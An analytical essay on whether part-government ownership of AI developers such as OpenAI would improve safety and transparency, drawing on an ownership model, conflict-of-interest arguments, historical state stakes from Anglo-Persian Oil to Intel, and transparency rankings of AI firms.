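The private owner works just as hard to cut costs whether the damage to quality is light or heavy, because the damage falls on someone else. Society benefits from this effort when the damage is light, but when it is heavy, most of the savings are offset by lost quality and the less energetic public manager does better. With these numbers, public ownership is better once each dollar saved destroys more than about 63 cents of quality.

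An AI company could cut costs by testing for fewer kinds of misuse or by giving outside experts a week with a model instead of a month. Customers can't see which tests the company skipped. Society is better off with the private company and its faster progress if the skipped tests would rarely have found anything, but that speed does more harm than good if they would have caught something dangerous.

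Competition would solve the problem if customers could judge quality for themselves. Hart and colleagues show that private suppliers then have exactly the right incentives, because they lose money when quality falls. This works for a model's coding ability, which programmers notice quickly, but not for the risk that a model helps a stranger build a weapon, since the victims may never have been customers.

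The model assumes that the government can see hidden quality but can't prove it in court. Officials who could not tell a careful safety test from a superficial one would also approve harmful cost cuts. Schmitz's *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered* extends the model to cases where one side knows more than the other, and finds that the two sides then waste opportunities in different ways depending on who owns the facility. A knowledgeable government director could narrow that information gap.

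Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, which means a higher λ. If the public manager were irreplaceable (λ = 1), the surplus under public ownership would rise from 1.86 to 3.19 in the heavy-damage case and from 2.73 to 4.69 in the light-damage case. Private ownership would still produce a slightly larger surplus in the light-damage case.

The model's biggest limitation is that it compares full private ownership with full public ownership and doesn't cover a company with both kinds of shareholder. Still, its logic suggests that the right to refuse permission matters more than the size of the stake. If the government held a passive 5% of OpenAI, the executives would need no more permission than they do now, so they would behave much like the private owner in the model. A golden share over releases would make them a little more like the public manager, but only in decisions about releases.

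### When the regulator owns shares

The discussion so far has assumed that the government would have good intentions as an owner. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who wrote a book about AI and democracy, doubt that those intentions would last once it owned shares. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, they support the senator's aims of public influence and shared wealth but argue that owning shares is a bad way to achieve them.

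If Nvidia grows from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, a fund's Nvidia shares double in value. The fund's managers would therefore support chip sales at home and abroad as eagerly as any private investor. Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect the government, as a shareholder, to remove regulations, suppress competitors and encourage people to use AI even where it is a poor fit. They point to American public pension funds, where the duty to earn a return overwhelms any wish to steer companies, and to Norway's oil investments. In their view, AI billionaires are open to government stakes because they expect to gain more from friendly policies than they would lose by giving up shares.

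The size of the conflict depends heavily on the size of the stake. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, which is roughly what the federal government spends in five hours. If a safety rule cut the value of every company in the Sanders bill's $7 trillion fund by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion. The yearly payment of about $1,000 to each American would fall by about $100, which voters would notice. The 10% is only an assumption, and a short delay to one model might cost much less.

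The conflict could affect decisions without anyone being corrupt. *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the commentator's newsletter scenarica, describes a hypothetical government meeting about a six-month delay. A fund manager, whose job is to protect the fund, points out how much the delay would cost. The safety officials can't put a similar figure on a disaster that may never happen. Over many such meetings, decisions drift towards earlier release. This scenario fits a fund that exists only to make money. But under the Sanders bill, the commission would also have to promote public safety, so its managers would have grounds to accept a loss.

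A state that owns an oil company can also face a conflict between its roles as owner and regulator, because oil companies pollute. The same newsletter's claim that AI is unusual, because a state wants its oilfield to thrive in both roles, therefore seems wrong. AI differs mainly in degree, since its regulator may need to hold back a company's most important product when it is most valuable. Axios noted that a stake would give the government a "vested interest" in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

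Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax AI companies, but a tax also gives the government a reason to want high profits. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so if a delay cost a profitable company $10 billion, the Treasury would lose about $2.1 billion in tax. A 5% stake would bear only about $400 million of the remaining $7.9 billion loss. By this measure, the government already has a larger interest in the profits of American AI companies than OpenAI's offer would give it. Shares do make the conflict sharper in one way, because their price falls on the day the delay is announced, even if the company has no profit to tax, and an official has to explain the loss in their accounts.

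### The state also pays for accidents

A private shareholder loses money when a release is delayed but bears little of the harm that an early release does to other people. A government bears much more of that harm because it pays for the emergency response, loses tax revenue when businesses close, and may lose the next election. A state shareholder could therefore be more careful than private investors.

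Whether a government shareholder would favor delaying a risky model depends partly on how much of the company it owns. In a hypothetical case, delaying a model would cost OpenAI 10% of its value, or $85.2 billion, while releasing it now would carry a 1% chance of an accident that costs the government $1 trillion, an expected cost of $10 billion. A Treasury that looked only at its own budget would prefer the delay if it owned 5% of the company, because its share of the loss from waiting would be $4.3 billion. If it owned 50%, its share would be $42.6 billion, and it would prefer to release. Private shareholders would prefer to release in both cases, even if the accident would bankrupt the company, because a 1% chance of losing everything has a lower expected cost than a certain loss of 10%.

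A government that holds enough ordinary shares to control a company also has a private investor's reasons to hurry. A small stake does little harm to the government's judgement, but it also gives the government little power over the company.

The argument that the state will be careful is strongest when one person is responsible for both the shares and the harm, and when the harm would be quick and easy to trace. A president who expects to be blamed for a cyberattack next month has a good reason to accept a lower share price. The argument is much weaker when one office manages the shares and another handles safety, or when the harm would be slow, uncertain or mostly abroad. Schneier and Nathan Sanders are more likely to be right in those cases.

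A stake could also improve a regulator's judgement. Officials with no shares get the blame for accidents and little credit for useful products, so they may delay releases too long. A modest share of the profits would give them a reason to consider the benefits lost by waiting.

None of this helps if officials use the company for their own ends. Hart and colleagues first assume that a government wants what is best for society, then drop that assumption. They find that politicians who take bribes tend to privatise too much, because private buyers will pay more in bribes, while politicians who reward their supporters with jobs tend to keep too much in public hands. At a partly state-owned AI company, rewarding supporters could mean building a data centre in a politically useful district with money that might have gone on testing.

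### Owning every competitor

OpenAI's plan and the Sanders bill would both make the government part-owner of several rival developers, an arrangement called common ownership. An investor with shares in only one company wants it to take customers from its rivals, but that incentive disappears if the investor has equal stakes in all of them, because a customer who switches from one to another brings the investor no gain.

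Suppose OpenAI could make an extra $10 billion in profit by launching a model three months early, and $8 billion of that would come at the expense of Anthropic and Google. An investor with 5% of OpenAI alone would gain $500 million, but one with 5% of all three companies would gain only $100 million.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, worries that common ownership would weaken competition because government directors would have the same goals at every company and would probably vote the same way. It doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordinating competitors. It also overstates the law by calling common ownership generally illegal. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which it cites, bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, but it does not bar an investor from owning shares in both, as large index funds do.

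Weaker competition might be good for safety. A developer that expects a rival to launch next week has a reason to cut its testing short. A shareholder in both companies has less to gain from one launching before the other, and would rather they both waited. But a government with 5% of each company and no votes could do little to make them wait, and developers in China would carry on regardless.

Managers might also work less hard. *Partial Public Ownership and Managerial Incentives*, a theoretical paper on competing companies, finds that incentives for managers weaken when the state owns part of every company in a market. When the state owns part of only some, either those companies or their private rivals offer stronger incentives, depending on how fierce the competition is. A stake in OpenAI alone could therefore speed up AI development, while equal stakes in every developer would be more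 likely to slow it down. Slower development would also delay useful products and better safety methods, since the same managers are responsible for those.

Common ownership could also make the government hostile to open weights. If it owned shares in companies that sell access to closed models, it would lose money whenever a free model took their customers. The scenarica newsletter predicts that a government shareholder would protect established companies from newcomers and justify this as a defence against cheap Chinese open-weight models. The government would also be the competition authority to which newcomers would complain. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that holding both roles is untenable unless they are strictly separated. Fewer open models might then reach the public, even if the companies the government partly owned published as much as before.

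## What have government directors and golden shares done in other industries?

Governments have appointed company directors and held vetoes over company decisions for more than a century, in industries from oil to steel. These cases are the best evidence of how officials use such rights. However, officials in those industries could usually see what was in dispute, such as a plant closure or a higher petrol price, whereas a weaker safety test at an AI company may go unnoticed.

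| Company | State's stake | Other rights and ties |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Persian Oil (from 1914) | 53% | Two directors, who could veto any board decision |
| Comsat (from 1962) | None | Three of 15 directors |
| Renault (2015) | 15%, briefly almost 20% | Double votes for shares held a long time |
| U.S. Steel (from 2025) | No ordinary shares | One director and a list of vetoes |
| Intel (from 2025) | About 10% | No director; must usually vote with the board |
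| MP Materials (from 2025) | Up to 15% | A loan, a price guarantee and a purchase contract |

### Anglo-Persian Oil's unlimited veto

Britain bought into the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, to secure fuel for its navy. Under an agreement of May 1914, the government invested £2.2 million, nearly all in ordinary shares. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*, this gave it 53% of the shares. It also gained the right to appoint two directors, either of whom could block any board decision. The Spectator (1914) reported that the price the navy would pay for its oil stayed secret.

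The company's other directors wanted some protection against such a broad power, and the Treasury gave them two kinds. They could appeal against a veto to the Treasury and the Admiralty, so one government director could not hold up the company on a whim. The Treasury also promised in a letter to use the veto only on matters of general policy, and gave four examples:

- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy;
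- a sale of the business or a change in its status;
- the working of new oilfields and the location of wells;
- sales of oil to foreigners, or unusually large sales to anyone else that might leave the navy short.

The Treasury refused to make this promise binding. Newspapers reported the gist of the promise in 1914, but the full letter did not come out until March 1929, when the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, had it printed in Hansard (1929), the record of Parliament's debates.

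Baldwin published the letter because critics wanted him to make the company cut its petrol prices. He refused, telling Parliament that officials had checked the oil companies' figures and that British prices were no higher than world prices. He also cited the promise of 1914. Because he gave both reasons, it is hard to tell how much the promise restrained him. The government also had a financial reason to leave prices alone, since as majority owner it would have borne about half of any fall in the company's profit.

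The two directors gave ministers a private channel to the company. According to the Chancellor, they asked the Treasury or the Admiralty for instructions when they needed them (Hansard (1922)). Parliament learned much less. In 1918 a member complained that the government had made no statement on the investment since 1914. Andrew Bonar Law, then Chancellor, referred him to the company's annual reports and its chairman's speeches (Hansard (1918)), which any shareholder could read.

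A government could write a similar list for an AI company that covers foreign access to its models and any sale of the business, and leaves ordinary launches to the executives. But Anglo-Persian's directors had only the Treasury's promise that it would keep to the list. Executives at an AI company under the same arrangement would have to guess whether the next government would keep the promise.

### Comsat's presidential directors

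Comsat, the Communications Satellite Corporation, is a rare American case of a president choosing directors for a private company. Congress created it in 1962 to build a global satellite network with other countries. The government owned no shares. Half went to the public and half to 163 telephone and telegraph companies, of which AT&T was by far the largest. The law, U.S. Congress' *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, had each group elect six directors and the president appoint three more with the Senate's consent. The clause creating the presidential seats gave those three directors no veto or special duties.

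The seats began as a political compromise. Lee Loevinger, then a senior Justice Department lawyer, told the COMSAT History Project that he had suggested them when the bill was stuck in the Senate. Presidents filled them with prominent outsiders. The first three were George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO trade union federation; Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors; and Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California. Directors could serve for a very long time. Meany was still on the board when he died in 1980, and President Carter nominated another AFL-CIO leader, Thomas R. Donahue, to replace him (Carter, 1980, *Communications Satellite Corporation Nomination of Thomas R. Donahue*).

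There is little sign that these directors changed what Comsat did. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), Breslow, who joined the company in 1966 and later became its corporate secretary, said the board worked by consensus and would postpone a vote until a worried director was satisfied. He recalled only one recorded dissent on policy, by a Comsat executive over a partnership with IBM. Consensus makes influence hard to trace, because a presidential director could have talked the others out of a plan before anyone voted. Still, this board was unusually well placed to interfere. Until the late 1970s it had to approve every purchase above $100,000, and Breslow remembered asking it to approve equipment that cost $105,000.

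Presidential nomination also did not guarantee that a director would act in the public interest. President Kennedy had nominated every member of the board that ran Comsat in its first months, before it sold any shares. Breslow heard from other directors that one member, who ran a Chicago bank, had insisted that his own bank handle Comsat's share transfers and had won in a very close vote. Breslow called the result a disaster for the company.

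The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated Comsat, had far more effect on it than the three directors. In the early 1970s the commission made Comsat put its new businesses into a separate subsidiary, and would not let anyone be an officer of both companies. It told AT&T to sell its Comsat shares if it wanted a bigger role in domestic satellites, and AT&T sold them in 1973. When Comsat and IBM planned a joint venture, the commission insisted on another partner, and the insurer Aetna joined. Joseph McConnell, Comsat's chairman for most of the 1970s, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Joseph McConnell* (1985) that Aetna took part only because of the commission's demand.

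Comsat also had directors whose employers were its customers and competitors. A board committee checked that contracts with companies such as AT&T had fair terms. Joseph Charyk, Comsat's first president, told the COMSAT History Project that the telephone companies' directors stayed out of discussions about how to enter the domestic market. A government director at an AI company would have a similar conflict whenever the company negotiated a defence contract, and could also stay out of those discussions.

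Comsat's technical record was good. It had the first commercial communications satellite in orbit in 1965 and global coverage by 1969. By its tenth anniversary, the network had ground stations in 49 countries and Comsat had cut its charges twice. The presidential directors evidently didn't obstruct this work, but they deserve little credit for it, since Congress had given the company a monopoly and NASA launched its satellites.

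### Renault and the price of a blocking vote

The French state had owned part of the carmaker Renault for decades when they disagreed over voting rights in 2015. A new law, the Florange law, gave long-term shareholders double votes unless a company's shareholders chose to keep one vote per share. Renault's board asked its shareholders to do so. According to R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, the economy minister, Emmanuel Macron, then spent about $1.3 billion to raise the state's stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, and the board's proposal failed.

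A few extra percentage points could matter because the proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so more than a third could block it. If the owners of 55% of the shares vote, a state with 15% of the shares casts about 27% of the votes, too few to block the proposal alone. With nearly 20% of the shares, it casts about 36% and can block it. If turnout is high enough, even the larger stake falls below a third of the votes cast, and the state needs support from other shareholders.

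Even after selling the extra shares again, the state would have 26% of the votes with 15% of the shares, if its shares counted double and nobody else's did. R Street says that the government wanted these votes to protect jobs and to keep its influence in Renault's alliance with the Japanese carmaker Nissan. The dispute was about who would control future decisions, and nothing in R Street's account suggests that it changed how Renault designed cars or what it spent on research.

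The US government could not easily copy France's approach at OpenAI or Anthropic, where a foundation, a trust and the founders hold much of the power. It would be more realistic at a company with one vote per share. France also had an advantage over every other shareholder because its parliament had written the voting rule.

### U.S. Steel and the Granite City plant

The US government got a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for about $14 billion. The share seems to carry no claim on profits. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global described it as a "hook" for appointing one director. U.S. Steel also can't move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, or close factories without the government's written consent, according to the terms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick published and Fortune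 (2025) reported. According to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), the company also needs consent to cut base pay before the end of 2030, delay $10.8 billion of planned investment, or buy American competitors.

The company's charter gives these powers to Donald Trump by name. While he is president, he or someone he picks must consent, and under any other president the powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, as Spotlight PA (2025) found in the company's filings. This contradicts the White House's statement that the share belongs to whoever is president.

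The government used its new power within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, where it had already shut down both blast furnaces. It promised to keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Lutnick told the chief executive, Dave Burritt, that Trump was invoking the golden share, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *Trump officials blocked US Steel from stopping work at plant*. On 19 September the company said it would keep supplying the plant "indefinitely". The White House later said it had blocked the plan by threatening to use the golden share, according to Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025).

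U.S. Steel refused to discuss the White House's account, so outsiders can't be sure why it dropped the plan. The local congresswoman, Nikki Budzinski, credited public pressure, and the steelworkers' union had also attacked the plan. Even without the veto, the company had reason to keep the administration happy, since tariffs protect it from foreign steel. But the veto is a plausible reason, because the company dropped the plan soon after a cabinet member called, and only weeks after announcing it.

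It is debatable whether the veto covered the plan. The agreement restricts closing or idling a plant, and a company that stops production but keeps everyone on the payroll could argue that it has done neither. The union accused U.S. Steel of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, while the company said it was complying in full. The threat settled the matter before a court had to interpret the agreement. An AI company with a golden share over "releases" could face a similar dispute about whether a limited test with selected customers counts as a release.

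In his *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the vetoes, and David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, to sit on the board. The companies had announced in June that the government would appoint an "independent" director. Shapiro is independent of Nippon Steel, but unlike Comsat's union leaders and university presidents, he is a serving official and will normally lose the seat if he leaves the government. Kimmitt also runs the agency that investigates whether foreign companies are selling steel in America at unfairly low prices, so he can veto U.S. Steel's plans and helps decide how much protection it gets from competitors.

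The White House made its threat two months before Trump named Shapiro, so it apparently did not need a director to find out about the Granite City plan, which U.S. Steel had announced. An AI developer would be unlikely to announce that it had cut a month from its safety testing.

### Intel's passive stake

Intel gave the US government about 10% of the company in August 2025, but no seat on its board. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees for director and anything else the board recommends, and against everything else. The exceptions are proposals that would breach the deal, make it harder for Intel to keep to the deal, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The department can vote as it likes on those.

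This stake is passive towards Intel's managers, but it weakens the other shareholders. If every shareholder votes and the government's 10% automatically goes to the board, opponents need about 56% of the other shareholders' votes to win a majority. Intel warned investors about this loss of influence.

The government must normally vote its Intel shares with the board, but it can vote freely on matters that affect Intel's relationship with the government. The same exception could matter a great deal at an AI company. If a developer's board asked shareholders to approve a permanent ban on military uses of its models, the government could argue that the ban would damage the company's relations with Washington and vote against it.

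The government also holds a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but it can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business within five years. In autumn 2026 the government's 433 million shares were worth roughly $41 billion, or about $95 each. At that price, using the warrant would give the government a paper gain of about $18 billion, mostly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. Intel's board can still sell control of the factories, but the loss to those shareholders would now be very large. A penalty like this can prevent a sale almost as effectively as a veto, without anyone in government having to take responsibility for blocking it.

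In return for shares in Intel, the Commerce Department agreed to release the company from its obligations under its main grant agreement, as far as the law allowed. Intel's obligations under Secure Enclave, a programme that makes chips for the military, stayed in force. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the deal lost worker protections guaranteed by the original grants, according to the news outlet SAN. The government had therefore exchanged conditions it could enforce for shares that it had to vote as Intel's board wished. A similar deal with an AI developer could increase the government's financial stake in the company while reducing its control over safety.

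Intel's lawyers were more worried about the government's power outside the company. They told investors that the government's "substantial additional powers" over the laws affecting Intel, together with its stake, might put off potential partners. They also warned that foreign governments might impose new restrictions on Intel, which made 76% of its sales abroad. Companies list even unlikely risks in their disclosures to investors, so these warnings are weak evidence of what will happen. But foreign customers could likewise be wary of an AI model from a company partly owned by the US government.

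### MP Materials

The Pentagon is owner, lender and customer of MP Materials, the only company producing rare earths from a mine in the United States. Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets, including those in weapons, and China dominates the supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock and up to $350 million more later, and to lend the company $150 million, according to a filing by MP Materials (2025). It also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main product and agreed to buy the magnets from a planned factory, both for ten years. The Pentagon would own about 15% of the company if it converted its first batch of preferred stock and used its right to buy further shares, according to Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public-Private Partnership with the Department of Defense* (2025).

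The Pentagon's roles as customer and shareholder conflict, because a customer wants low prices while an owner gains from high ones. If the market price fell and the Pentagon had to pay MP Materials $100 million to make up the difference, it would recover at most about $15 million through the value of its shares. The Pentagon is therefore mainly a customer paying for a secure supply, although the deal also gives it a share of some profits, according to *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025).

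MP Materials would have to take the Pentagon's wishes seriously even if the Pentagon owned no shares, because no other customer is likely to offer such terms. But the Pentagon can't easily threaten to leave a company it has promised to support for ten years, particularly when there is no other American mine to turn to. An AI developer that relied on government loans and guaranteed purchases would be in a similar position, though the government would have several other developers to choose from.

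### The whole portfolio

By autumn 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 deals that gave the government shares or the right to buy them, for a total of around $30 billion, according to Wall Street Journal and Council on Foreign Relations figures published in Mint. The Cato Institute counted companies instead of deals and found 41, CBS News reported. Fourteen of the 43 deals were in chips and at least 16 were in metals, minerals and other natural resources. Nine quantum-computing companies had also agreed to give the government stakes, but most of those deals had not closed.

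Most of the government's stakes are small. It agreed to take about 2% of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, for instance, and to pay $35.6 million for 10% of Trilogy Metals, an exploration company. Intel makes up most of the portfolio's value, and its share price is volatile. The government's Intel shares peaked at $61 billion, then lost about $20 billion within weeks.

Nobody manages these holdings as a group. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Journal that Washington had many dealmakers and no chief investment officer. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, the Pentagon holds the MP Materials shares, and Trump personally holds the golden share in U.S. Steel. How state ownership affects a company may therefore depend on which official it deals with.

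After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government held large stakes in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG. It planned to sell them once the companies recovered, and did. SAN notes that the Intel and MP Materials deals, by contrast, include no plan to sell the shares. Future presidents will inherit them and whatever influence they carry.

### Does state ownership bring stagnation?

R Street argues that government ownership of important technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline", and that AI would be no exception. It illustrates the argument with three European companies, Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and Renault, but doesn't compare them with similar private companies or look for state-backed companies that did well. Examples chosen this way can show that a problem is possible, but not how often it happens.

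Only the Deutsche Telekom example is really about stagnation. The German government kept a large stake after privatising the company in 1996. R Street says that the company then lobbied to protect its old copper network instead of building fast broadband, and that Germany fell behind the competitive markets of Scandinavia. But the largest telephone companies in Norway and Sweden, Telenor and Telia, also had big state shareholders, so state ownership alone can't explain why Germany was slower. Differences in competition between networks, which R Street also mentions, seem a better explanation, although a government that owns the dominant company may be slow to encourage its competitors.

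Airbus is evidence that politics can damage engineering, but weak evidence that state ownership makes a company decline. In 2006 the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule. R Street blames the way governments had divided the work between countries, and describes the French president and German chancellor negotiating over whose workers would lose their jobs. Airbus's chief executive called political interference "a poison". Yet R Street concedes that Airbus built competitive aircraft and challenged Boeing, as governments had created it to do. Boeing, which has no state owner, delivered its own 787 more than three years late.

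The third company R Street cites, Renault, lost a dispute over voting rights. R Street offers no evidence that this harmed Renault's technology. It also calls the French state's stake a golden share, but France used ordinary shares and a law that also applied to other companies. That mistake obscures the difference between owning part of a company and having a veto over its decisions.

The broadest evidence R Street cites is research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which links poor performance and political interference to the degree of state ownership across dozens of countries. But governments often own railways, post offices and failing manufacturers that would struggle under any owner, so the link may partly reflect which companies governments end up owning. The finding is also hard to reconcile with R Street's claim that a minority stake of any size gives a government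 powerful control. If harm rises with the degree of ownership, a 5% stake in OpenAI should do much less harm than the 50% stake in the Sanders bill.

Comsat and Anglo-Persian are both evidence against the word "reliably". Comsat built a global network in a few years with presidential appointees on its board, and Anglo-Persian grew into one of the world's largest oil companies under a majority state owner. These two aren't a random sample, because people remember companies that succeeded, but neither are R Street's three examples. Comsat is also an imperfect test because the government had directors there but no shares. Intel's share price has risen sharply since the government invested, but this happened during a boom in chip stocks, and the rise is weak evidence that Intel's technology has improved.

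R Street has a stronger argument when it says that governments with influence over a company tend to use that influence for political ends. Granite City and the A380 are both consistent with this. R Street worries that officials could shape what AI models tell people, and cites the history of radio licensing and broadcast regulation. Governments did pressure broadcasters that way, but as regulators, and they could press an AI company the same way without owning any of it.

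### What predicts real influence

The size of a state's stake is a poor guide to its influence. Britain owned most of Anglo-Persian but did not intervene in its petrol prices. The US government apparently kept a U.S. Steel plant running even though it owned no ordinary shares in the company. Size matters most near a legal threshold, as at Renault, where a few more percentage points helped the state block a proposal.

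A veto over a fixed list of decisions is a better guide, at least for those decisions. It seems to work when officials care about the outcome and know about the decision in advance. The government's two directors at Anglo-Persian could veto anything, but Baldwin did not want to fight over petrol prices. At U.S. Steel, Trump wanted to save jobs in Illinois, and threatening to use the veto was enough. One episode is weak evidence, however, and U.S. Steel might have backed down without a golden share because it also depended on the administration for tariffs.

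Governments' other powers have had wider effects than their directors and golden shares. The Federal Communications Commission reorganised Comsat and pushed out its biggest shareholder, while the three directors appointed by the president had little visible effect. Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign before the government owned any Intel shares, and the government had a 10% stake within days. MP Materials depends more on the Pentagon's purchases than on its votes. A government that regulates an AI developer, buys from it and controls its access to foreign markets would probably have more influence through those powers than through a 5% stake. A veto over releases could still matter in a dispute over a particular model, if officials knew enough about the model to want to stop its release.

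## Are AI developers with state owners more open?

Several governments own small parts of AI developers, and their stakes have made little visible difference to what those companies publish. Gulf state funds have money in Anthropic, which got the best grade for sharing information in a 2026 ranking, and in xAI, which got a D. France's state investment bank owns part of Mistral, which came last overall in that ranking. Switzerland's Apertus, one of the most open models, came from public institutions and has no shareholders.

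### Two measures of openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed common measure, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including tests for dangers; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles misuse. The average score fell from 58 a year earlier to 41, although the researchers had also made many indicators stricter.

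Releasing a model's weights satisfies only one of the 100 indicators in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so a company can release them and still score badly. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did this, scoring 32 and 26.

The second measure is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. One of its six categories is information sharing, including incident reports and the standing instructions a company gives its models. The category also counts how a company lobbied on safety laws and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the grade is only a rough guide to disclosure.

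| Developer | Notable state investors in 2025 | Flagship's weights in 2025 | Transparency score, 2025 | Information-sharing grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | None | Open | 95 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | Qatar's fund | Closed | 26–46 | B+ |
| OpenAI | Abu Dhabi's MGX | Closed | 26–46 | B- |
| Meta | None | Open | 26–46 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | None known | Open | 32 | D- |
| Alibaba | 1% of a media subsidiary | Open | 26 | D |
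| Z.ai | Chinese city funds | Open | No score | D |
| Mistral | Bpifrance | Closed | Under 20 | D- |
| xAI | Funds from Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman | Closed | 14 | D |

Developers that release their weights score higher on average, but two companies account for the difference. IBM and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. IBM and AI21 sell mainly to other businesses, as does Writer, a closed developer that also scored well. Without those three, open and closed developers both average about 30. Business customers probably want to know where a model's training data came from before they build products on it, and demand from these customers seems to increase transparency more than releasing weights does.

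### Gulf funds in American developers

MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, put money into OpenAI and xAI in 2024 and into Anthropic in 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has stakes in Anthropic and xAI. Most of the exact percentages are not public. The stakes look passive, and the Qatari fund has no seat on Anthropic's board.

Anthropic and xAI both have passive Gulf state investors, but they differ widely on safety and transparency. Anthropic had the best grade in five of the Future of Life Institute's six categories. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which also tied for the lowest transparency score among the 13 companies Wan and colleagues assessed. If passive state stakes pushed companies towards openness or secrecy, the two should look more alike. Any effect of the Gulf money was too small to show up beside the differences between the companies'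 own policies.

The comparison only partly applies to an American stake. Unlike Qatar, the US government could regulate Anthropic, order it to restrict a model or cancel a Pentagon contract, so the company might pay more attention to its wishes even if its shares carried no votes.

### Falcon and Apertus

The Technology Innovation Institute, owned by the Abu Dhabi government, has released the weights of its Falcon models since 2023. It also published papers on its methods and released a sample of about 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the filtered web text used to train the first models. At first the Institute wanted royalties from companies that made more than $1 million from the larger model, but it soon dropped the demand. Abu Dhabi apparently cared more about winning users and prestige than about revenue.

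Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, went further with their model Apertus. They released the weights, the training code, and enough documentation for others to reconstruct the training data. They built the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which supported the work with a grant on its Alps supercomputer, according to *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report. On the blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders say that the training data was appropriately licensed and that Apertus easily beats OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on transparency and compliance with EU rules. They concede that it doesn't seriously compete with those models on performance.

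That gap in performance helps explain the openness. A model well behind the frontier is less likely to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, so its developers can publish almost everything at little risk. The Swiss universities also have no investors who would lose money if a competitor copied their work. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, the company's models could still help attackers, and the private shareholders who owned nearly all the rest would still want to protect their investment.

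Apertus and Falcon therefore show what public bodies can do when they control the whole project. It is harder to say how much more open they are than the best private developers. "The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index" scored only companies, so Apertus and Falcon have no scores to compare with IBM's 95. IBM's score does show that a developer can be very transparent without a state owner.

Schneier and Sanders want governments to build more public models like Apertus. They distinguish this from "sovereign AI", in which a country pays for a domestic AI industry. In their view, sovereign AI requires public investment but doesn't guarantee public control. Mistral is a good test of that claim.

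### Mistral and its public investors

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, is the closest existing match for OpenAI's proposal because it is a private developer with a few small public shareholders. When Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, its existing investors included Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, according to Caisse des Dépôts, the public financial group that owns Bpifrance jointly with the state.

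A year later, Mistral raised €3 billion, including more public money, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the new investors. The Scaleup Europe Fund, a privately managed fund with European Union money, co-led the round, according to Oman Observer's *French AI Mistral raises $3.5 bn amidst strategy shift*. Belfius, a bank that Belgium nationalised in 2011, was already an investor.

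None of these stakes can be very large. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became Mistral's main shareholder in 2025 with 11%, according to École Polytechnique (2025), so Bpifrance must have owned less than that. Public and private investors in the 2026 round together bought at most about 14% of the company. ASML received a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee but described the role as advisory. Bpifrance is not known to have a seat and, as a smaller shareholder, is unlikely to have negotiated much more influence than ASML.

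The French state is also a customer of Mistral. *CDC Partners with Mistral AI* (Torregano, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Caisse des Dépôts agreed to buy the company's products for 19 of its subsidiaries, starting with 40,000 licences and possibly rising to 100,000. A customer of that size could ask for safety-test results as a condition of the contract, though it could also keep them private.

Mistral became much less transparent while it had this public backing. Its transparency score fell by 37 points, or more than two-thirds, between 2024 and 2025. Mistral satisfied none of the 34 indicators on training data, computing power and other inputs. It didn't disclose who supplied its computing power, though nine of the 13 companies did.

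Part of the fall may come from how the researchers scored Mistral. They assessed Mistral Medium 3, whose weights Mistral had not released, although it releases the weights of many other models. Mistral also wrote its own transparency report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled one from public sources. But Anthropic also stopped writing its own report in 2025, and its score fell by only five points.

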